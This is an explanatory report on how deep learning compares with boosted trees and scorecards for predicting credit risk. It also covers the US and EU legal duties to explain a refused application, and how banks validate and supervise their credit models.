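*Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk* (Sirignano, Sadhwani and Giesecke, 2016) used the monthly records of more than 120 million American mortgages from 1995 to 2014. Its neural networks predicted whether a borrower would stay up to date, fall behind, lose the home or repay the loan early. For borrowers who were up to date, logistic regression predicted early repayment in the next month with an AUC of 0.65. A network with one hidden layer reached 0.72, one with five layers 0.74, and an average of eight five-layer networks 0.76. Most of the improvement came with the first hidden layer. The paper did not compare the networks with boosted trees, which might have captured much of the same gain.

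They also used each model to choose the 20,000 mortgages out of 100,000 that it rated most likely to stay up to date. A year later, 8.1 percent of the loans chosen by logistic regression had been repaid early, compared with 4.1 percent of those chosen by the five-layer network. The share in foreclosure was 0.30 percent for logistic regression and 0.19 percent for the network, while the share 30 days behind on payments was slightly higher for the network. If an early repayment costs the investor 5 percent of the loan and a foreclosure costs 40 percent, the network's portfolio lost 46 percent less. Because about four-fifths of that saving came from avoiding early repayment, the result is good evidence for using networks to invest in mortgages but much weaker evidence for using them to decide who gets one.

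### Foundation models for tables

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, are the networks that have now overtaken boosted trees on credit tables. Their developers train them in advance on a huge number of tables, most of them synthetic, each with its own relationship between the columns and the outcome. For each table, the network is given some rows with their outcomes and has to predict the outcomes of the others. After enough training, it can do the same with a new table. A lender gives it past loans with their outcomes, along with the new applicants, and the network returns a probability of default for each applicant. Its weights don't change, so the lender doesn't have to train its own model.

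Baesens and colleagues tested 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. The foundation model TabPFN-3, the newest version of TabPFN, had the highest average AUC, 0.764, followed by another foundation model, TabICLv2, with 0.760. The best older method was CatBoost, a program for boosted trees, with 0.750. The foundation models' lead was small but consistent. Across 70 tests, a foundation model had the highest AUC in 57 and CatBoost in only four, even though the researchers tuned CatBoost to each dataset and did not tune the foundation models.

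The lead was larger when data were scarce. The researchers shrank some of the larger datasets and, in a separate experiment, deleted some defaults to make them rarer.

| Data | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 loans | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 15 percent of borrowers default | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25 percent of borrowers default | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

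TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost fell from 0.023 with 750 loans to 0.009 with 30,000. CatBoost ran on its default settings in these experiments, so tuning might have narrowed the gaps. Where 15 percent of borrowers defaulted, boosted trees achieved four-fifths of TabPFN-3's improvement over logistic regression. A lender that uses a plain scorecard therefore has much to gain from a more complex model, and can get most of that gain without deep learning.

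TabPFN-3 also underestimated the default rate on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.4 percentage points, while logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. The AUC does not reveal this error because it depends only on the order of the scores. A lender that refuses applicants above a 12 percent risk would approve more people than it intended if the model understated their risk. The lender can correct the probabilities afterwards, but Baesens and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how well such corrections work when there are few defaults.

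### Transaction histories and loan officers' notes

The best-documented use of deep learning in lending is at Nubank, a digital bank based in Brazil. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes the bank's nuFormer, a transformer that takes customers' transactions as input. The bank turns each transaction into a short series of codes for its amount, date and description. The network first learns to predict the next code in a customer's history, much as a language model predicts the next word. The bank then trains it together with a second network, which uses 291 ordinary columns of data such as credit bureau scores, to predict whether the customer will be 65 days late on a payment six months later.

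Nubank's previous model used boosted trees on the 291 columns. The new model raised the AUC by 1.25 percent, about three times the improvement from a typical successful upgrade. An AUC of 0.750, for example, would rise to about 0.759. Nubank now uses the new model in credit decisions for more than 100 million customers.

Further tests showed that the improvement came from the transactions. A neural network that used only the table's 291 columns beat the boosted trees by just 0.08 percent. The table still contributed more to the combined model than the transactions did. In an experiment on a smaller sample, removing the table lowered the AUC by 2.83 percent, while removing the transactions lowered it by 0.96 percent. Some of the columns already summarised the same transactions, so the network gained by finding patterns that the bank's developers had missed.

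The British digital bank Revolut reports a much larger gain. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov et al., 2026) describes a family of transformers trained on 24 billion banking events. The largest raised the AUC for credit scoring by 12.4 percent over Revolut's earlier model. The bank publishes only percentage changes, so outsiders cannot tell how good that earlier model was. A medium-sized version gained 10.1 percent, and most of that gain remained when the network was trained only to predict default, without first learning from the banking events. This suggests that the earlier model was weak or had much less information, whereas Nubank's network was compared with strong boosted trees.

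Revolut's largest model also improved fraud detection. The share of frauds it caught rose by 65 percent, and the share of its alerts that were correct rose by 17 percent, again relative to an unpublished baseline. Visa has trained a similar network on about six billion card transactions. According to *TREASURE* (2025), by Yeh and colleagues, it is fast enough to assess payments as they are processed.

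Text helps most when a borrower has few financial records. In *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 4,172 loans to very small farming businesses, using the usual figures about each borrower, the loan officer's written assessment, and measures of four climate risks over the 12 months before the loan. Networks that used only the text or only the climate data predicted default better than a model that used only the usual figures, and combining the sources worked better still. The result may not carry over to salaried people with long credit histories, whose standard records are far more informative and whose income depends less on the weather.

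### What a small gain is worth

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a lender in a year, and 500 of them would default if it approved them. To turn an AUC into a number of defaults, assume that the scores of future defaulters and of everyone else follow two bell curves of equal width. If the averages of the two groups are d standard deviations apart, then

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. CatBoost's average AUC of 0.750 corresponds to d = 0.95, and TabPFN-3's 0.764 to d = 1.02. The table compares a generous lender, whose cutoff lets through the safest 8,000 applicants, with a strict one that approves the safest 3,000.

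| | AUC 0.750 | AUC 0.764 |
|---|---|---|
| Generous lender: defaults among 8,000 approvals | 240 | 228 |
| Generous lender: approvals at the same 3.0% default rate | 8,000 | 8,250 |
| Strict lender: defaults among 3,000 approvals | 37 | 33 |
| Strict lender: approvals at the same 1.2% default rate | 3,000 | 3,530 |

If each default costs $5,000, the generous lender saves about $60,000 of its $1.2 million in annual losses. That would hardly pay for the staff to build and check a new model. A lender with a million applications would save about $6 million, which helps explain why much of the published work comes from very large banks and card networks.

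The strict lender saves less money but can expand its lending by 18 percent, compared with 3 percent for the generous one. Published results from the business lender Slope are of a similar size. *CADENCE* (Wu and Huang, 2026) describes a small transformer that reads a company's bank transactions and predicts when each regular payment will next arrive. Slope feeds these predictions into its existing credit model, in place of features from an older method for detecting regular payments. The change raised the KS statistic by 4.8 percent, compared with about 6 percent in the invented example. The KS statistic is the largest gap, at any cutoff, between the share of defaulters refused and the share of good borrowers refused. Approvals rose by 18.2 percent at the same loss rate, or losses fell by 13.1 percent at the same approval rate. A modest improvement on a summary measure can therefore be worth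 a lot to a selective lender.

### Why gains shrink in use

Most benchmarks test a model on loans from the same period as its training data. In use, the model scores later borrowers, who may behave differently, a change called drift. Drift affects every kind of model, but a flexible one may lose more of its advantage if it has learned patterns that last only a few months. Nubank tested nuFormer on the six months after its training data ended, and the gain over boosted trees persisted. A recession would be a harder test. Sirignano and colleagues found that state unemployment explained more of mortgage borrowers' behaviour than any other variable, and that its effect depended on how high unemployment already was.

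Lenders also don't know whether the people they refused would have repaid. The lender in the earlier example with eight kinds of applicant refuses everyone with both high card use and a recent missed payment. If its records contain only loans made under that policy, it cannot tell from them whether the interaction between the two should add 0.8 to the log odds, 2, or nothing. Complex models beat scorecards largely by finding interactions like this one, but no model could learn it from those records.

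The same gap makes new models hard to compare with old ones. A test on approved borrowers measures how well a model ranks people who passed the old model. But many of the 250 extra approvals in the table above would be people who failed the old model, so the lender has no outcomes to check them against.

A lender can buy data on how refused applicants handled loans elsewhere, or estimate their outcomes statistically, which is called reject inference. Approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse is more reliable than either, but expensive. If it approved 100 applicants with high card use, a missed payment and a long credit history, about 27 would default. At $5,000 each, those defaults would cost $135,000 before counting interest from the other borrowers, more than twice what the generous lender saved by switching to the better model.

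Some apparent accuracy gains came from leaks, where the inputs contained information about the outcome being predicted. Nubank found a leak when it compared its current records with older copies. When customers paid off "buy now, pay later" purchases early, the system changed the dates of earlier transactions, so a model trained on the current records could use information from the future. Nubank now gives the network each transaction as it was recorded on the day of the prediction. Leaks are easier to miss in raw data than in a table of 20 columns that a developer has checked individually. For example, a lender that trains a model on loan officers' notes has to make sure nobody added to them after the borrower fell behind on payments.

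### Which decisions satisfy the first premise

Deep learning most clearly improves accuracy in card fraud detection, where the data are long sequences and feedback is quick. It also improves accuracy in lending to existing customers at banks such as Nubank, which have years of transactions for millions of people. It may do the same in small-business lending, since most applications already include bank statements.

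For an ordinary loan application, judged from a table of credit characteristics, deep learning's advantage over boosted trees is about 0.01 AUC and has appeared only with the latest foundation models. This advantage is too recent to have affected lenders' earlier decisions to avoid deep networks. Schmitt (2022), in *Deep learning in business analytics*, listed opacity, computing demands and a shortage of skills as obstacles to adoption, but added that deep learning did not outperform older methods on tabular data. A lender that had tested both would have had good reason to choose boosted trees even if it fully understood how the network worked. The same is probably true of insurance pricing, which also relies mainly on tabular data.

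Bank capital is harder to classify. Tabular foundation models have their biggest lead when defaults are rare, as they are among large companies and governments. But the best of these models also understated the default rate, which could leave a bank with too little capital.

Even where deep learning predicts better, its opacity could deter a lender. But the lender does not always have to choose between an opaque model and a less accurate one. Slope's neural network, for example, only forecasts payments, and an analyst can compare each forecast with the date the money arrives. The existing credit model still estimates default risk.

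## The legal duty to give a refused applicant reasons

A lender must tell refused applicants why it turned them down, even if it uses a neural network that predicts default better than older models. In the United States, it must list the main factors that counted against the applicant but need not explain how they counted. In the European Union, applicants usually have to ask for the fullest explanation, which must cover how the lender or credit bureau used their data. Neither American nor EU law bans lenders from using opaque models.

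### What an American lender must say

In the United States, the duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress amended in 1976 to require lenders to give reasons. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau administers. A lender must send an adverse action notice when it refuses an application, closes an account, worsens the account's terms or declines to raise a credit limit. For an application, the notice is generally due within 30 days after the lender receives the complete application. The notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. An applicant who accepts a counteroffer, such as $6,000 when she applied for $10,000, has no right to reasons under ECOA.

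Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a federal appeals court found the reason "credit references are insufficient" too vague, even though the regulators' sample form had a similar entry.

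The official commentary on Regulation B adds several rules:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the model did not use income, the notice cannot give income as a reason.
- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant will not see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The commentary's example is the age of her car.
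- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".
- No fixed number of reasons applies, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- If an application passes the scoring stage and a member of staff then refuses it, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed.

These rules demand accuracy but very little detail. They also leave "principal" undefined, so much depends on how the lender picks the reasons.

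### Choosing the reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons when a lender uses a credit scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people whose total was at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest below that average.

The two methods can give different answers. Suppose a lender uses a four-line scorecard with a pass mark of 125, and an applicant scores 70. The figures in brackets show how far she falls short of each average.

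| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 20 | 30 (10) | 50 (30) |
| Missed payments | 15 | 40 (25) | 42 (27) |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 30 (20) | 33 (23) |
| Time at address | 25 | 30 (5) | 35 (10) |
| Total | 70 | 130 (60) | 160 (90) |

The refused applicant did worst on missed payments and length of credit history when compared with people who narrowly passed, but on card use and missed payments when compared with all applicants. A lender giving two reasons could defend either pair under the commentary. Both pairs are true because the size of a shortfall depends on the comparison group.

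Both methods require each factor to have its own points, as in a scorecard. Boosted trees and neural networks don't assign points this way, so a lender using them must first divide the score among the inputs with a separate technique. The commentary allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but does not specify how to test for similarity.

This uncertainty favours scorecards, because ECOA protects lenders that follow the official commentary in good faith. A lender with a scorecard can be fairly sure of that protection if it uses one of the two methods the commentary describes. Lawyers cannot give the same assurance to a lender with a neural network, even though it may well comply.

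### The factors behind a credit score

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires further disclosures when a lender relies on a report from a credit bureau or similar company. The lender must name the company and, if a credit score was used, disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it. The limit rises to five if one of the factors is the number of inquiries, or times lenders have checked the person's file.

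The ECOA reasons must explain the lender's decision, so they can differ from the FCRA key factors, which explain only the credit score. Suppose high card use lowered an applicant's bureau score the most, but the lender refused her because her income was too low for the loan. Card use will come first among the key factors, but the ECOA reasons must include income, and both lists can be correct. Under the commentary, a lender cannot satisfy ECOA just by passing on the key factors.

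An applicant's rights also depend on how the lender obtained its data. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history. If the lender bought the record from a reporting company, it must name that company, and the applicant can then check her file there. If the lender asked her landlord directly, the FCRA lets her ask the lender in writing, within 60 days, what kind of information it relied on. A lender whose model draws on many sources can therefore owe an applicant several duties for a single refusal.

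### The CFPB's guidance on complex algorithms

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that ECOA does not permit a lender to use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot identify the reasons for a refusal, and that failing to understand one's own methods is no defence. The agency added in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

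In a second circular, 2023-03, the CFPB addressed lenders that use unusual data but give standard reasons for their decisions. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, the agency said, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender thinks the profession predicts income. Similarly, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops should probably say more than "purchasing history". It might have to name the type of shop or the goods she bought.

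According to the National Consumer Law Center's online library page *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, the CFPB withdrew the first circular on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal covered 67 guidance documents in all.

This had little effect on lenders' duties, because a circular sets out how the agency reads existing law and creates no new obligations. ECOA still requires specific reasons, and the commentary still requires them to accurately describe the factors the lender scored. An applicant can still sue a lender that breaks these rules and may win punitive damages of up to $10,000. However, lenders now have less guidance on how precise a reason must be when it comes from shopping or bank-account data, and less cause to expect the CFPB to pursue vague reasons.

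Consumer advocates take much the same position as the withdrawn circular. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues in a submission to members of Congress that a model is not ready for use if the lender cannot explain why it refused someone credit. ECOA supports this if "explain" means accurately stating the principal reasons for a refusal, since a lender that cannot do so may not use the model. But ECOA does not require anyone to be able to follow the model's calculations, so an opaque model with reliable post-hoc explanations could comply.

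### Reasons and discrimination

Congress also intended the notices to prevent discrimination. The CFPB, quoting earlier court decisions, explained that lenders are less likely to base a refusal on race or sex if they know they must explain it. This works better against a biased loan officer than against a model that uses no forbidden characteristic but still refuses one group far more often, because each notice covers only one applicant and doesn't compare groups.

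Until July 2026, Regulation B also recognised claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral policy disadvantages a protected group more than others without sufficient business justification. A rule that took effect on 21 July removed them. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, an analysis by the American law firm Cooley, ECOA still forbids lenders from intentionally using a neutral factor as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. State laws and the federal Fair Housing Act may also still allow disparate-impact claims. None of the main changes Cooley lists concerns adverse action notices.

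In November 2026 the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, PYMNTS reported. An applicant whose notice gives "employment history" as a reason would learn that her lender used such a record, but not whether the record disadvantages one group more than another. Since July, such a disparity alone no longer breaches Regulation B.

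### Colorado's new law

Colorado is adding state duties to the federal ones. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces a 2024 law and applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers lending, insurance, hiring, housing and several other areas when an automated system's output materially influences the decision. It excludes fraud-prevention systems and mostly exempts insurers that already comply with a separate Colorado law on algorithms.

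Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the lender must describe in plain language the decision and the system's role in it. It must also tell the applicant how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The lender may withhold trade secrets if it tells the applicant it is doing so. The statute does not require a list of the factors that lowered the applicant's score, so on that point it demands less than ECOA.

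The lender must offer applicants human review of the decision where commercially reasonable, and explainability matters more when an applicant requests it. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and may not simply default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output, but not the source code or the model's weights. As with ECOA, a lender could use a neural network if it could reliably identify those factors.

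Lawmakers tried to avoid making lenders send two notices. Under the Act, a federal adverse action notice is enough if it also meets Colorado's requirements. Cooley calls this a limited safe harbour but omits that condition, which matters because a notice containing only reason codes does not describe the role of the automated system. Most lenders will probably have to add a few lines, which the Act expressly allows.

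The state's attorney general had to write detailed rules before the Act takes effect. His office filed the first draft on 11 August 2026 and accepted comments until at least 26 October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that the state had adopted the rules. They apply to existing loans as well as new applications and specify when a firm may decline a request for human review.

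Lenders objected to both the Act and the drafts. In its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Pre-Rulemaking Comments* (2026), the American Financial Services Association complained that the Act goes substantially further than comparable laws and does too little to avoid duplicating existing ones. In October, Crenshaw wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. He asked for at least 12 months to comply and noted that the state had published no estimate of what the rules would cost businesses.

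For credit, Crenshaw's objection to naming data sources is stronger than the objection to disclosing scores. The October draft required firms to name every source of personal data, which they could do only if they knew where their suppliers and data brokers had obtained it. A lender that buys a score from a company that buys data from several brokers may not know, and tracing it all could be expensive. Crenshaw also opposed giving applicants their final scores on request, because someone could use the scores to work out how a model operates, but FCRA already requires lenders to disclose the credit scores they use in refusing applicants.

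Crenshaw also criticised the draft's test of when a system has influenced a decision. The draft presumed influence if the reviewer had seen the system's output and the decision agreed with it, though the firm could rebut this with evidence. He pointed out that the presumption would apply even to a reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently. Without a presumption like this, however, a firm could avoid its duties by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends.

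The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called for stronger rules. The Act had already dropped much of the 2024 law. Cooley notes that the cuts included annual impact assessments and a duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Enforcement will probably be modest as well, because only the attorney general can enforce the Act, firms usually get 60 days to correct a violation until that provision expires in 2030, and lawmakers budgeted for less than half a full-time post.

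### The European right to an explanation

In the European Union, the duty comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under Article 15(1)(h), someone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The firm normally has a month to reply, and fines for breaking these rules can reach 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.

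Lawyers disagreed for years about what the GDPR requires companies to tell people about automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist...* that the duty covers only general information about how a system works, not the reasons for a particular decision. The EU's Court of Justice has since interpreted the duty more broadly in two cases about credit scores.

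The first, *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), concerned a German woman whose bank refused her a loan after receiving her score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores in general, but it withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that applicants otherwise could not get an explanation from anyone, because the bureau could deny making a decision and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

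The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), began when a phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit bureau had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual explanation does.

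The Court also limited when firms can refuse access by citing trade secrets. Austrian law had generally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret. Under the ruling, a firm that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling reduces secrecy, but it does not make complex models easier to understand.

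### Consumer loans and the AI Act

The GDPR leaves a gap when an employee takes a real part in the decision, because the decision is then not solely automated. The Consumer Credit Directive, (EU) 2023/2225, partly closes this gap for consumer loans of up to €100,000, excluding mortgages. National laws based on it have applied since 20 November 2026.

Article 18 of the directive covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the decision. If the lender refuses her, it must tell her so without delay, disclose any automated processing and inform her of her right to have a person assess her case.

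Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to an explanation when a firm uses a "high-risk" AI system to make a decision that significantly and adversely affects them. The firm must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes creditworthiness assessment, recruitment, and pricing for life and health insurance, but not fraud detection or car insurance. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so in lending it should matter most for mortgages on which staff make the final decision. It may make a bigger difference to rejected job candidates, who have had few such rights.

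EU lawmakers have postponed the rules on high-risk systems in these areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the provisions that define which systems are high-risk, so Article 86 will probably have little practical effect until then.

The table compares the main duties.

| Law | What triggers it | What the applicant can learn | Must she ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Refusal or worse terms | The principal reasons | No, or the notice tells her how |
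| FCRA | Refusal based on a credit report | The company that supplied it, and any score used with its key factors | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Adverse outcome that an automated system materially influenced | The system's role, and details of the system and data | Only for the details |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decision | How the firm used her data to reach the result | Yes |
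| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessment involving automated processing | The logic of the assessment and its effect on the decision | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision using a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes |

### When the true reason is hard to state

A notice can comply with American law and still mislead. The invented lender with eight kinds of applicant refuses people who have both high card use and a missed payment, but approves those with only one. Its notice to the applicant with all three marks against her could correctly list both factors. She would probably conclude that she had to address both, but paying down her cards would be enough, because it would lower her log odds from −0.4 to −2.2, just below the cutoff of −2. Regulation B does not require the lender to tell her this. Under *Dun & Bradstreet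 Austria*, a European lender might satisfy its duty by telling her.

Her short credit history adds 0.6 to her log odds, so the lender did score it, and the commentary's methods could well list it as a reason. But a short history never changes this lender's decision, since it also refuses people with long histories for high card use and a missed payment. Whether a short history is a principal reason depends on whether "principal" refers to the score, which the commentary's two methods use, or to the outcome.

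Other factors are hard to put into words. Suppose an American lender used a neural network that processes bank transactions, as Nubank's does. Its inputs would be thousands of separate payments. Naming one payment would be precise but useless, while "account activity" is about as vague as the "purchasing history" that the CFPB criticised in 2023. The lender would need a reason in between, such as "salary payments have become irregular", and evidence that the network had responded to that pattern. The lender could not substitute a more familiar reason, such as low income, just because the two often occur together.

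A European lender has to meet the Court's demand for a concise and intelligible explanation, but simplifying the explanation may make it match the model less exactly. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya et al., 2024) compared explanation techniques with the requirements of several areas of European law, including the GDPR. It found that each area calls for explanations with different properties and that current techniques do not fully provide them. The techniques were weakest at reflecting the model accurately and indicating how uncertain their explanations are.

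A reason can also be accurate and clear but give the applicant nothing to act on. If a lender refuses a 22-year-old because of her short credit history, she can only wait. The reason may still help her find a mistake in her record, which was one of Congress's aims in 1976. If she has had a bank loan for four years but the lender's file shows four months, she can have it corrected and apply again.

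A refused applicant has fewer options if her data are right but the model is wrong, for example because it gives too much weight to a short history. A list of factors would not reveal the error. In Colorado, her right to correct inaccurate data does not extend to predictions or scores, so she would have to ask for human review. The European directive also lets her ask the lender to review its assessment. In either case, the reviewer must recognise that the score is wrong before correcting it, which is difficult if the lender's staff do not understand how the model produced it.

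## The bank's duty to understand and test its models

A bank needs to understand far more about its credit model than it has to tell any applicant. An adverse action notice explains one refusal by listing the few factors that counted most. The bank also needs to know whether the model's predictions are right on average, which borrowers they are wrong about, and how they would change if unemployment doubled. A bank could give accurate reasons for every refusal, as the law requires, and still lose money on the loans it approved because its model understated every applicant's risk of default by a third.

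Supervisors expect banks to guard against this through model validation, in which people independent of the developers review whether a model is sound and fit for its use. For 15 years the American standard was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Under this guidance, validators check whether a model's design, data and assumptions make sense (conceptual soundness) and compare its predictions with what borrowers went on to do (outcomes analysis). They also keep monitoring the model in use, because borrowers, products and markets change.

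Understanding and testing a model depends on "effective challenge". The people who criticise a model need the skill to find its faults, a reason to look for them, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. If they find faults too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model.

### Validating a scorecard

The invented lender's formula is a scorecard with one combined characteristic added:

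log odds of default = −4 + 1.0U + 1.2M + 0.6Y + 0.8UM

A validator can question every number in the formula. High card use (U), a missed payment (M) and a short history (Y) should all raise the risk, and they do. Standard statistical tests show how far each weight might be wrong by chance. Just by reading the formula alongside the lending policy, the validator can see that the 0.8 for having both high card use and a missed payment looks suspicious, because the lender makes no loans to such applicants. The developer would have to say whether the figure came from older loans, bought data or guesswork.

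Outcomes analysis comes next. The formula gives applicants with high card use and no other marks against them a 4.7 percent chance of default. If the lender has made 2,000 such loans, it should expect about 95 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently of one another, the number would usually fall between 76 and 114. Suppose 130 default. If the predictions for people with low card use are right, the weight on card use is too low, and raising it from 1.0 to about 1.3 would correct the error. Before changing the weight, the validator should rule out a downturn, when many borrowers default together and the count can fall outside that range even if the weights are sound.

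Defaults take a year or more to appear, so the Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks to monitor early warning measures as well. A lender might track how many borrowers miss one of their first three payments. The agencies also told banks to study overrides, cases where staff depart from the model's output. If loan officers often overrule a scorecard and turn out to be right, the scorecard probably needs revision.

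### Validating a neural network

Outcomes analysis works the same way for a neural network, because a bank can count the defaults without knowing how the model reached its predictions. Conceptual soundness is much harder to assess.

FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes how lenders validate machine learning models. Validators begin with the questions they would ask about a scorecard, such as whether the data represent future applicants and why each input should help to predict default. The developers then have to justify using a complex model. They often build a new traditional model for comparison. Lenders generally choose the complex model only if it predicts better, though they differ on how much better it must be. The developers must also justify settings such as the number of layers, usually by showing that other settings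 gave worse results.

Next, validators examine the relationships the model has learned, using post-hoc techniques such as Shapley values and individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots. An ICE plot shows how the prediction for one applicant changes as a single input varies and the others stay fixed. A partial dependence plot averages these curves over many applicants.

Averages can hide the patterns that justify using a complex model. Suppose a network has learned the invented lender's formula exactly, and one applicant in ten has missed a payment. Moving from low to high card use raises the log odds by 1.8 for that applicant and by 1.0 for the other nine, so the average line rises by 1.08. A validator looking only at that line would probably conclude that card use adds about 1 for everyone. The ICE plots would show the two groups, but a network with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs of inputs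 that might interact, and 161,700 groups of three. Nobody can inspect a plot for each, so validators have to guess where to look or trust another program to search.

FinRegLab says the review takes longer than for logistic regression because the models have more inputs, the lender must choose explanation tools and train its reviewers to use them, and unfamiliar technology attracts extra scrutiny. The explanation tools may need validation too. In FinRegLab's tests, some identified a model's important inputs, but others did no better than simple benchmarks.

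A review can also stall because the reviewers disagree about what counts as success. Some of the experts FinRegLab consulted believe a model is conceptually sound only if someone can justify each input and relationship in it, which existing tools cannot do for the most complex models. Others think a good overall picture of the model's behaviour is enough. FinRegLab describes this as a difference in emphasis between understanding how a model behaves and why. It reports that experts may be closer to agreement on tree-based models than on neural networks, partly because lenders have used trees more. This gives a bank a reason to prefer boosted trees, even though they are opaque too, because its validators are more likely to know what evidence will satisfy an examiner.

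Faults are also harder to repair. If a network predicts 95 defaults in a group of borrowers and 130 occur, the error cannot be traced to a single weight. The bank can adjust the predictions for that group or retrain the network, but retraining can change all 30,000 weights and alter the scores of applicants the fault did not affect. Validators then have to repeat much of their work. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper, notes that it is unclear what counts as a change to an AI model under existing rules, which matters most for models that update themselves as new data arrive.

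### Models the bank cannot inspect

Many banks buy their models from vendors, which may withhold the code, data and method. Supervisors still hold the bank responsible for the models. FinRegLab found that some vendors give only a high-level description, while others supply extensive documents to help small lenders validate the models. Some vendors cannot share everything because their own data suppliers forbid it. Checking a vendor's work also takes expertise that many small banks lack, which is often why they use a vendor.

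A bank can still test such a model from outside by submitting past applications, comparing the scores with how the loans turned out, and varying one input at a time. But if the vendor trained the model on credit bureau records that include the same loans, the model will look more accurate than it is. The bank therefore needs to know when the training data ended, which only the vendor can tell it.

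Regulators differ on how well a bank must understand its models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Japan's regulator accepts validation based on the best available information, and that SR 11-7 allowed banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparisons with other models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter and forbids firms from considering a third-party model fit for purpose unless they fully understand it.

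A purchased scorecard can cause these problems as easily as a purchased neural network. Some vendors would support a certification scheme in which a standards body reviews their technology once for all their clients. That could relieve small banks of work they cannot do well, but each bank would still have to check that the model suits its own borrowers.

### The American guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis, monitoring and effective challenge, but is shorter and looser.

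| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Support for a model's design | Theory, generally backed by published research and industry practice | Theory for some models; interpretability measures or benchmarking for others |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
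| Use before validation | If validation isn't feasible, for example for lack of data, with extra controls | Also for an urgent business need, with extra controls |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

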